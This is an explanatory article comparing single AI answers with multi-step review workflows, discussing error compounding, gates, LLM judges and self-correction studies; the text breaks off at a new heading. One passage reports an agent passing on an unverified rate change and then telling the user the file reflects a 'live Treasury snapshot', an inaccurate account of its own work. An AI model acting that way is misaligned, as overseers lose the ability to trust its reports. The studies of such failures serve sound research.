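# Review workflows and single AI answers in consequential tasks

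## What separates a single AI answer from a review workflow?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. A single-shot output is a model's answer to one request, used without a separate check. A review workflow is a sequence of steps in which software, another model or a person checks the AI's output before it takes effect. For example, a hospital might add a model's summary directly to a patient's record, or have a doctor compare the summary with the notes first.

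Extra review steps often remove errors. But a check can also hide an error by approving it, and connecting the steps can introduce errors that a single answer could not have had. Whether the extra steps help overall depends on what each step examines and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

### The range between the two ends

Most working systems fall in between. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang first published in December 2024, covers most of the designs in the table below. The table lists human approval last because it can be the final step in any of the other designs.

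| Design | How it runs | What can stop or correct the result |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | One request, one answer, straight into use | Nothing |
| Chain of prompts | Each request works on the output of the one before | A check between two steps, if the designer adds one |
| Draft-check-revise loop | One request writes, a second criticises, and the first revises until a stopping rule applies | The critic, if the rule lets it refuse a draft |
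| Voting | Several models, or several runs of one model, do the same task, and a rule combines the answers | Disagreement between the answers |
| Agent with tools | A model chooses its own steps, searches files or runs code, and reads what comes back | Failed actions, limits on its permissions, pauses for a person |
| Human approval before release | A person sees the finished work and accepts, changes or refuses it | The person |

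A handoff is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input. A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop, correct or return the work. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model outlines a document, a gate checks the outline against set criteria, and the model writes the document only after this check. Some gates are ordinary software, while others use an LLM judge, a language model that assesses a model's output.

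Voting works only as far as the voters fail in different ways. Often they share correlated errors, meaning errors that several models or reviewers make on the same items, so that their agreement proves little. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, explain why with a standard formula from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

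Bias is the systematic part of the error, which recurs in every run. Variance is the part that changes from run to run, and noise is what no method can remove. Taking more samples shrinks the effect of variance and leaves bias where it was. If every run misreads the same line of a budget in the same way, the vote is unanimous and wrong. (The formula is exact for numerical answers under squared error. For a yes or a no, Cai and colleagues rely only on the general split between errors that resampling can reduce and errors that it cannot.)

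An agent picks its own route through a task, which gives the designer fewer fixed places to put a gate. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) addresses this by placing agents inside a workflow that fixes the overall order of the work but leaves an agent some freedom within each step. Such systems depend on checkpoints and memory. A checkpoint is a saved state, or a planned pause for approval, from which people can inspect, resume or undo the work. Memory here means whatever a workflow carries forward: the conversation so far, shared files, and notes kept between sessions.

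### Why counting steps does not settle it

Current reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Within one request, a model may try an approach, find a flaw in it and start again, so a single answer can take many internal steps. Cai and colleagues distinguish reasoning, which generates the next move, from process control, which determines whether to commit to that move, verify it, try an alternative, go back or decline to answer. They accept that training has moved some of this control into the models, but they leave open whether anyone can verify the internal version or rely on it in unfamiliar conditions. They add that the reasoning a model displays does not necessarily show how it reached its answer.

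A useful way to distinguish a review workflow from a single AI answer is to ask whether anything outside the answering process can stop or correct the result. That requires evidence the process did not produce and the power to reject the result. A program that compares a payment with the amount on the signed application and blocks a mismatch has both. So does an editor who opens the cited report before an article is published. Both are doing a source check, which means comparing a claim with the document or record it came from. A reviewer who only judges whether a claim sounds right can easily miss a well-written falsehood.

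By this test, an agent that works for a whole day can still deliver a single-shot output. Its searches and programs give it outside evidence, but the agent decides how to interpret that evidence, and if its final answer goes straight into use, nobody else has had a chance to object. A manager who clicks "approve" on two hundred files an hour has the power to refuse but no evidence on which to base a refusal. This is nominal review, in which human approval is recorded without any real examination. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, can weaken the judgement even of reviewers who do examine the work.

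### Two clerks, then two prompts

Accountants used separation of duties long before AI. Under this rule, no one person controls a transaction from beginning to end, so the clerk who requests a payment cannot also approve it. Banks call a version of this rule "maker-checker" or "four eyes". Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, drew on commercial practice to write a security policy for computers. Military rules concentrated on keeping information secret, but they argued that a business needs above all to keep its data correct. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, from the audit office of the US Congress, still lists segregation of duties among the controls for federal agencies.

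Small organisations often have too few people to segregate duties. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules* offers them a substitute, a source check that doesn't involve AI. Someone who knows the reporting requirements periodically reviews some of the reports and traces the key information back to its underlying support.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) applied something similar to language models in *Self-Refine*, but they used the same model as both maker and checker. The model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it, with the earlier drafts and comments in view. The comments had to be specific enough to act on. For example, a model asked to add up the numbers from 1 to N might write a slow loop, comment that a formula gives the same sum at once, and then rewrite the code to use the formula. The rounds ended at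 a fixed limit or when the model's own feedback signaled that it should stop.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) describe a four-step method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In the stricter versions, the model answers the questions with the draft hidden, because a model tends to repeat a mistake that is in its context. In one example, the model is asked for politicians born in New York, and its draft includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it answers "Chicago", and she is removed from the final list.

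Hiding the draft removes one source of error, but the model still draws on the same knowledge when it checks its answer. If it wrongly states that someone was born in New York, it may well repeat the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection and addresses it by combining the method with retrieval, which lets the model look things up in documents. A human checker also brings knowledge separate from the model's.

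### When a task is consequential

A lot of AI output needs no review workflow. A bad suggestion for a birthday message wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. A task becomes consequential when a mistake would harm someone who did not choose the tool, when the result is hard to undo, or when the same system handles so many cases that one flaw repeats across all of them. The most consequential tasks have all three features.

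European law uses much the same criteria. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must weigh before adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. The criteria include whether the people affected can reasonably opt out, whether a human can override the AI, whether the outcome can easily be corrected or reversed, and how intense the harm could be and how many people it could reach. An outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. These provisions come into force in December 2027 for the uses on that list.

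The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* uses a narrower definition, under which a consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to education, work, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services, or the terms on which the person gets them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. After an unfavourable decision, a person may ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and training for the job, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must not default to the system's output. A nominal reviewer may have the authority but meets none of the other requirements.

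The same statute exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, provided that they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. Without this exemption, much ordinary office software would need a legal notice. But the exemption is also a weak spot, because a summary that leaves out the decisive fact can determine the outcome of a case without recommending anything.

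### One grant application, decided twice

A hypothetical foundation gives money to small health charities. A rural clinic asks it for $40,000 over two years to run a dental van. The thirty-page application includes last year's accounts, which show reserves of $310,000. According to a footnote, donors gave $290,000 of that for a new building, and the clinic may not spend it on anything else. The foundation's rules exclude applicants with large reserves. The foundation wants AI to decide the application, pay the money and publish the reasons on its website.

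The clinic did not choose the tool. Other funders may read the published reasons and remember them after a correction, and the foundation handles nine hundred applications a year the same way. So the task is consequential, even though a private grant to a charity does not obviously fall under any of Colorado's headings.

With one prompt, a staff member uploads the application and the rules and asks for a decision, a payment instruction and a paragraph of reasons. The answer arrives within minutes, and software acts on it. The answer may be perfectly good, but it may also contain a fabrication, such as a statement that the clinic never reported on an earlier grant when there was no earlier grant. Or the model may misread a budget of $40,000 over two years as $40,000 a year, so that the foundation commits $80,000. Both are errors of commission, which add or alter something.

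An omission leaves out something that should be there. If the model omits the footnote, the clinic looks rich and the foundation turns it down, for reasons that cite a correct figure from a real page. The output contains no false sentence that would reveal the error. Any of these mistakes would be an escaped error, meaning one still present when the foundation uses the output. The first person likely to notice is the clinic's director, reading the website.

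In a review workflow, a model first extracts the main facts (amount, period, reserves and number of patients) into a form. A source check compares each entry with the page it came from. A model then uses the form to draft the decision and the reasons, and an LLM judge assesses the draft against the foundation's rules. Software pays the money and publishes the reasons only after a programme officer approves the file at a checkpoint.

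The source check has a good chance of catching the $80,000, because the budget page plainly gives a total of $40,000. That chance depends on the check's detection rate, the share of real errors it finds. If a year's forms contain fifty wrong entries and the check finds forty, the rate is 80 per cent and ten wrong entries remain. The check will also raise false alarms, flagging correct items as wrong. For example, it may flag the clinic's legal name because the letterhead uses a different one, and somebody then has to spend time confirming that the entry is correct.

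The workflow handles the footnote worse. The form has a box for reserves but none for restrictions on them, so the extraction step enters $310,000 and omits the restrictions. The source check finds $310,000 in the accounts and passes it. The drafting step writes a refusal, the judge finds it consistent with the rules, and the officer opens a file that has already passed two checks. The foundation has made the same mistake as before. Each check was right about what it examined, but neither examined the application as a whole. The officer is falsely reassured because they take the passes as a verdict on the whole application.

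Fabrication can recur even after the source check, because that check runs before the draft exists. If the model invents a sentence while drafting, only the judge checks it, and the judge has no record of past grants to compare it with. A second source check on the finished reasons would close that gap, but the foundation might not think to add one.

The workflow's memory causes a mistake that could not have happened with the single prompt. The clinic applied unsuccessfully last year, and the workflow kept a note that its charity registration had lapsed. The clinic has since renewed it, but no step updates old notes, so the new draft cites the lapse as a reason for refusal.

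When the clinic complains, the foundation has to work out whose error it was. The officer relied on the source check, the team that designed the form assumed the officer would read the application, and an outside company supplied the judge. With a single prompt, the foundation would at least have known to ask the person who sent it first. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI that accountability can become diffuse when several parties take part in an agent's life cycle. It advises organisations to define each party's responsibilities, require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and audit the human oversight regularly.

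## What happens to an error as it passes from step to step?

In the foundation's workflow, the first step lost a footnote, and as a result the foundation published a refusal at the last step. How often an error affects the final result depends partly on how error rates combine across the steps and partly on how each step handles the errors it receives.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a mistake, a chain of *n* steps gives a correct result with probability *p*ⁿ. For example, a chain of ten steps that are each 95 per cent reliable gives a correct result in about 60 per cent of cases (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

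If a gate after each step finds and repairs 80 per cent of errors, then of the five cases in a hundred that go wrong at a given step, it repairs four and leaves one. The ten-step chain then succeeds in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of cases.

Gates also raise false alarms, which can lead a workflow to replace a correct item with a wrong one. If that happens to 2 per cent of correct items, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.971, and the chance that all ten steps succeed drops to 75 per cent.

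| Steps | No gates | Gates that repair 80% of errors | The same gates, if they also spoil 2% of correct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 56% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 23% |

In general, a gate improves a step only if

error rate × share of errors repaired > success rate × share of correct items spoiled

If a step is 95 per cent reliable and a gate repairs 80 per cent of its errors, the gate introduces as many errors as it repairs when it spoils 4.2 per cent of correct items. If the step improves to 99 per cent, that limit falls to 0.8 per cent, so the same gate can help a weak model but harm a strong one.

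The position of the gates makes no difference in this arithmetic. A single check at the end that found and repaired the same 80 per cent of errors would also bring the ten-step chain to 90 per cent. Any case for checking early has to rest on something the formula leaves out, such as errors becoming harder to find or repair as they pass through later steps.

Errors also add up when a model does the whole job in one step. If a model fills in a table of 1,000 entries and gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of its tables will be free of errors. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and counted a document as complete only if every item in it was correct. The largest documents required about 61,000 tokens of output on average (a token is a word or part of a word). Four models completed none of their 240 documents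 at that size, and the best, DeepSeek V4 Flash, completed 41. The test switched off the models' reasoning or set it as low as possible, so models that work through a problem first may do much better.

### Why real chains depart from the formula

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but in real chains they rarely do, partly because later steps inherit what earlier steps produced. Elina (2026) uses *p*ⁿ only as a rough guide in *Maat*, a paper on gate software from the company that makes it, because an early defect can grow as later agents reuse it. Even a step that follows its instructions perfectly will fail if its input is wrong.

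Steps can also share a weakness. If one model performs all ten steps, it may get the same confusing applications wrong every time. In the extreme case, all ten steps fail on the same 5 per cent of applications, and the whole chain is right 95 per cent of the time instead of 60. However, a gate with the same weakness would miss the errors in those applications.

The handoff itself can also damage information that both sides would have handled correctly. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared models that did their own searching with models that delegated the work to other models. Delegation brought no consistent gain in accuracy. On questions about things the delegating model could not have known from its training, delegation sometimes produced much worse answers than the same model gave when it used the search tools directly. Recurring problems included distorted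 questions and findings that got lost on the way back. For example, a model that has never heard of an event may describe it wrongly when it asks another model to look it up.

An error can even gain credibility when one agent hands it to another. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a paper about agents falsely accused of error, describes a finance worker who pastes in a line saying that the approved dollar-to-euro rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88, and tells an agent to have a second agent edit the rate file. The governing records give 0.92 as the approved rate for the period, and only the external Treasury feed can show a later change. The first agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passes the instruction on immediately. The second agent changes the rate and confirms that the file contains the new value. The first agent then checks the edit and tells the worker that the file reflects the "live Treasury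 snapshot". Both agents check the file only against the instruction, not against the feed.

### Twenty edits with nobody looking

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives when a model edits it repeatedly without review. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and uses real documents of a few thousand tokens each.

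To score a model, somebody would normally have to write out the correct version of every edited document. The three Microsoft researchers avoided this with round trips. For example, a model receives the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation and splits it into one file for each category of expense. In a fresh session, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the score is the similarity between the ledger that went in and the one that came out. Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions.

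The scoring ignores differences in style. Software first breaks each document into its parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, while writing the amount as 0.2 kilograms does not change it.

All 19 models lost content. After 20 interactions, the three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted about 25 per cent of the content on average, and the average across all the models was about 50 per cent. The last column of the table shows what the simple formula predicts if every round trip does as much damage as the first.

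| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Formula's prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

The comparison is rough because these are similarity scores, not chances of success. Even so, the damage grew more slowly than it would under steady compounding, partly because the averages mix easy and hard fields. Easy documents stay nearly intact through all ten round trips and raise the average, while hard ones are badly damaged early. Python code was by far the easiest field, and 17 of the 19 models kept it essentially lossless. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

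The table also shows that a short trial can miss a large difference between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after twenty. An organisation that tested both models on one round trip would have seen almost no difference between them.

Within a single run, the decline was usually sudden. A model would preserve a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80 per cent of all the damage. This is mildly encouraging for anyone designing a gate, because a check that compares the document before and after each edit has to catch a few large failures instead of hundreds of tiny ones. A simple row count might expose the damage done by weaker models, which mostly deleted content. But the strongest models mostly kept the content and corrupted it, and a ledger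 with the right number of rows and some wrong amounts would pass that count.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by about 6 points on average, though GPT 5.4's fell by only 3. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much text, and they often rewrote files by hand when they could have used code, which can move a row without retyping it. GPT 4.1 used code for 10 per cent of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45 per cent, so the disadvantage may well disappear as models get better at using tools.

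Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up to the paper, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with limited human checking between steps. It adds that the tools were simpler than those in commercial products, many of which also have built-in verification. Microsoft sells such products, but the point is fair. DELEGATE-52 tests a chain without gates, so it shows how much error gates would need to catch but doesn't measure how much they would catch.

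OpenAI has also released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol since GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026. Final scores within the GPT family had already risen quickly, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. The 25 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for a system bought today. The difference between Python and most other fields may last longer, because developers can train models most easily where software can check the answer.

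### How a wrong figure turns into a conclusion

DELEGATE-52 measures how much damage accumulates. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) asked whether an error also becomes harder to find. They built a chain of four agents for financial analysis. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

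The paper's opening example concerns Boeing. The Researcher gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates from the wrong figure that costs rose by 8.3 per cent. The Writer explains that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds", perhaps because of its supply chain. The Reviewer has no filings to check and approves the analysis as well structured. By then, a reader who doubted the 8.3 per cent would have to reconstruct the calculation to find the figure behind it.

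Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions about real company filings. A program raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined the text after every stage. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor with no access to the true figures. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's original text.

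| Text examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the fall in detection came early, when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The Reviewer changed little, and detection hardly moved. In the final version, both detectors missed the same 82 of the 346 errors (23.7 per cent).

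Some of these 82 errors may have disappeared altogether, although the paper treats them all as having survived and become invisible. Every percentage in the table is a share of all 346 planted errors, so a false number that the Writer left out of the report still counted as undetected, even though the detectors had nothing to find. This probably happened often, since in a later experiment with a different model, about four in ten planted errors disappeared before the final report without any check. The fall from 72.0 to 50.9 per cent therefore overstates how much harder the surviving errors became to detect.

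Stronger models noticed more of the planted errors at the first stage, where detection is easiest. Llama 3 70B found 51.4 per cent and Qwen3.5 397B found 87.0 per cent. All the models did better with percentages than with dollar amounts, because a profit margin that jumps by several points often looks absurd, while a large company's costs could plausibly be an eighth higher. Even a more capable auditor will struggle to spot a believable wrong number without the filings.

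### Did early gates win a fair contest?

For its best-known result, *The Hallucination Snowball* compares three versions of the chain, this time running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks, the second had a check after the last agent, and the third had a gate at every handoff that marked wrong figures and passed the corrections to the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
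|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude from this that the timing of a check matters more than the choice of method. The gates were useful, but the comparison cannot support so strong a claim about timing, because the end check could only flag errors in the finished report, which then went out unchanged. A check that doesn't lead to corrections will fail at any step, and the 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check is probably chance variation between runs.

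The program in the earlier experiment still found 67.1 per cent of the planted errors at the last stage. If an end check could repair two-thirds of the errors left in the report, the share that survived would fall from 58.4 to about 19 per cent, close to the 16.2 per cent with the gates. Real repairs would be less tidy and might mean redoing the whole analysis. But the experiment did not test an end check that can send the report back, which is the version most organisations would want.

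The gates also had an advantage that few workflows have, because they could compare numbers with reference values for the same questions the agents were answering. Only one of their 266 interventions flagged a correct figure. A bank that compares a payment with a signed instruction has a similar reference, but an analyst writing about next year's market doesn't. The planted errors also suited the gates, since they were all numerical, at least moderately large, and introduced right after the first agent. The gates would have missed a wrong interpretation or an omitted footnote.

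The case for concentrating on the first gate is also weakened because the paper's figures appear to understate how well the third gate worked. According to the paper, the first gate caught 75.4 per cent of errors, the second 51.7 per cent and the third 10.7 per cent, so almost 90 per cent of errors were beyond recovery by the third handoff. These rates appear to be shares of all 346 errors, including those the chain had already removed. Only 24.6 per cent of the errors were still in the text when the third gate ran, so by catching 10.7 per cent of the total, it caught more than four in ten of those that remained.

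The three gates used the same matching method, so they missed the same items. As a result, 23 per cent of errors escaped all three, whereas only about 11 per cent would have done so if each gate had missed errors independently. Adding the second and third gates raised the total caught from 75.4 to just 76.9 per cent.

Catching an error did not always fix it. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the gate removed a false number but the next agent did not replace it with the correct one, so the analysis was missing a figure. This helps to explain the lower quality score, although that score measured only internal consistency, not accuracy. Singh and Pawar suggest supplying the correct value directly instead of adding a note asking the next agent to use it. They also suggest, but did not test, having agents pass labelled fields and citations to one another so that each number stays linked to the filing.

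The mechanism is plausible even without the exact percentages, because "$71.2 billion" is easier to compare with a filing than "significant cost headwinds" is. A check should come before the step that makes this comparison hard, which may be the first step, as it was here, or a much later one. The chains ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small and now old, so whether the advantage is as large with current models is unknown.

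### What more agents add

A chain is only one way to arrange agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested five arrangements with nine models and six sets of tasks, 260 configurations in all. They gave each arrangement roughly the same computing budget so that a team could not do better simply by using more. The failure rates below are calculated from the paper's average success rates.

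| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Trace-level error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.4% | 1.0 | none possible |
| Independent agents, with their outputs joined together unchecked | 63.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Agents that debate with each other | 52.3% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| A coordinator that checks the others' work | 53.7% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| A coordinator plus debate | 54.8% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

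Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as a measure of the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, and they estimated it from the text that the agents generated while working. It does not mean that independent agents gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. To compare wrong answers, they divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's, which gives about 1.1 to 1.3. On the averages in the table, independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as one agent. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, the effect of the coordination measure on predicted success was indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.658).

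The coordinator did reduce certain kinds of mistakes. A single agent lost track of facts it had already established in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the task. With a coordinator, this fell to 8.3 per cent. But teams also had coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which a single agent cannot have. The most elaborate arrangement had by far the most of these failures.

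Adding agents had almost no effect on average across all the tasks (−0.3 per cent), but the effect varied widely between tasks. On a set of financial research tasks, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered it from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent, a relative loss of 70.0 per cent. The financial work was easy to divide, with one agent reading regulatory news while another searched company filings. To craft an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item, in that order. When a team split these steps, one agent researched a recipe that was instantly available and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

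Adding agents also tended to help less, or to do harm, once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This fits the arithmetic of gates, since a strong worker leaves few errors to remove and plenty of correct work to disturb. The 45 per cent figure is uncertain, because the regression term behind it is only tentative once the analysis accounts for having just six sets of tasks. The threshold did fit 94 per cent of model-task combinations in two of those sets, however. The best models in the study date from 2025, and stronger ones will be above the threshold on more tasks.

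### Which steps to check

Checking every step is expensive, so Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, looked for the steps where errors do the most harm. They ran a workflow normally and recorded the result. Then they damaged a single step, by changing its instructions, removing some of the earlier context or replacing its output with something faulty, and reran every later step. They measured how vulnerable the step was by how much the accuracy of the final result dropped. Repeating this across more than 100 workflows gave them over 15,000 recorded runs.

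The last step was the most vulnerable, followed by the first. Middle steps mattered least because later steps often corrected their mistakes, though middle steps that combined many inputs were riskier than the others. Sherlock therefore gives priority to the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs when its checking budget is limited. With the same budget, this worked better than placing checks at random or at even intervals. The complete system, which also chooses a suitable type of check for each step, improved accuracy by 18.3 per cent on average compared with no checks.

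This seems to contradict the advice in *The Hallucination Snowball* that the last gate is hardly worth having, but the two experiments damaged their workflows in different places. Singh and Pawar planted every error at the beginning, so a late gate could only find mistakes that had already passed through the earlier steps. Ro and colleagues damaged every position in turn, including the last, where no later step could correct a new mistake. In their workflows, the steps that followed a damaged middle step could also recover from bad input, which the financial agents could not do. The main worker in the tests was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on mathematics, coding and general instructions, and stronger models might recover more often.

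A consequential task should be checked at both ends of the workflow, and the two checks should look for different things. In the foundation's workflow, the early check would compare the extracted facts with the application and look for any footnote or condition that changes their meaning. The late check would compare the finished reasons with the sources, which the workflow currently doesn't do. The drafting step combines the form, the rules and last year's note about the clinic, so Sherlock's rule would mark it as risky even if it came in the middle.

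A well-placed gate still needs correct rules. Elina tested gates made of ordinary software in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims. The gates checked each handoff against a written contract that covered terms such as permitted discounts and payout limits. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. Elina later found that the scoring had counted some false alarms as successes, and reviewed all 94 cases in which a gate had stopped the work. Of these, 58 involved real defects, including 13 that nobody had planted, and one was a legitimate request for help. The other 35, or 37 per cent, were false alarms.

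Hospital triage did worst, where 17 of the 22 stops were false alarms. Some gates treated a patient's truthful answer of "no allergies" as missing information. Others had become stricter because of failures left over from earlier, unrelated runs. If a false alarm counts as failed work, the workflows with gates scored lower than those without in four of the six cases. That count is harsh, since a person could review the stopped work and release it, but it is about right for a workflow with nobody available to do so.

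Tests of current models show more clearly the limit on what a gate can spoil. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested Jev, a component that takes over certain decisions from a working model, such as whether to accept an answer. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, adding Jev as a checker raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.00 to 66.43 per cent. It lowered the rate of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.86 to 81.07 per cent, and the four other models tested also did worse with it. Jev could have been equally good at checking in both cases. A checker that corrects 35 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 12.5 per cent of right ones would help the weaker model and hurt the stronger one by almost exactly these amounts.

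In one of the weaker model's tasks, Jev rejected a cell that contained a formula where the task required a value, and the model then supplied the value. In one of GPT-6.1 Sol's tasks, some spreadsheet cells were meant to be blank. Jev rejected the blank cells, and GPT-6.1 Sol filled them with the word "Keep", which made a correct answer wrong.

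## Can AI models find their own mistakes, or each other's?

When Jev checked the strongest model's spreadsheets, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Many workflows have the model check its own work, which is even cheaper, but how much this helps depends on whether the model can recognise its own mistakes. A different model may do better, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

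### The same error in two places

A model that leaves a mistake in its answer may lack the knowledge to see it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by changing only where the error appeared. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues a reply of its own that already contains the words "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the error when it is in the user's message but not when it is in its own reply.

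The benchmark has 2,047 questions, from sums like this one to long mathematics problems with genuine mistakes by language models. Tsui measures the "blind spot" as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model still reaches the right final answer. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7 per cent when the error was the user's but only 42.7 per cent when the error was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5 per cent.

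Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models could usually fix the error once prompted to look again. However, every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a right answer.

The 64.5 per cent figure is also a poor guide to how often models miss their real mistakes. Planted errors are often ones the model would not have made, so it has the knowledge to correct them. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, so for most real mistakes the apparent author made no difference.

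### Why the position of an error matters

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models usually write polished ones, so the data contains few cases of a writer stopping to fix a mistake. In five common training collections, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. The model improved on mathematics even though almost none of the examples were about it, which suggests that it learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

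In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's response to an error depends on who appears to have written it. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told it to audit its work. In other versions they also repeated the step, character for character, as a message from the user, a result from a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes significantly raised the share of errors that the model named and rejected, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never named the wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but did so in 86.7 per cent of cases when the same arithmetic appeared as a memory entry.

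Repetition alone does not explain this, since a second copy placed inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points. A general warning did not help either. Qwen2.5 72B named 16.7 per cent of the errors when told to audit its reasoning, and none when told that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong.

Chen and colleagues used only 30 tasks for each combination and chose tasks on which the model had already let the error pass. Their figures are therefore better evidence of why the failure happens than of how common it is. Naming the error also made little difference to the final answer, because the models often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong step. In a workflow, an unmentioned error can still do harm, because a later step may use the uncorrected figure.

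One sentence in a workflow's instructions can also remove the benefit. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5 72B to treat the memory entry as true and not to verify it, the share of wrong claims the model adopted rose from 3.3 to 70 per cent.

### Do reasoning models still have the problem?

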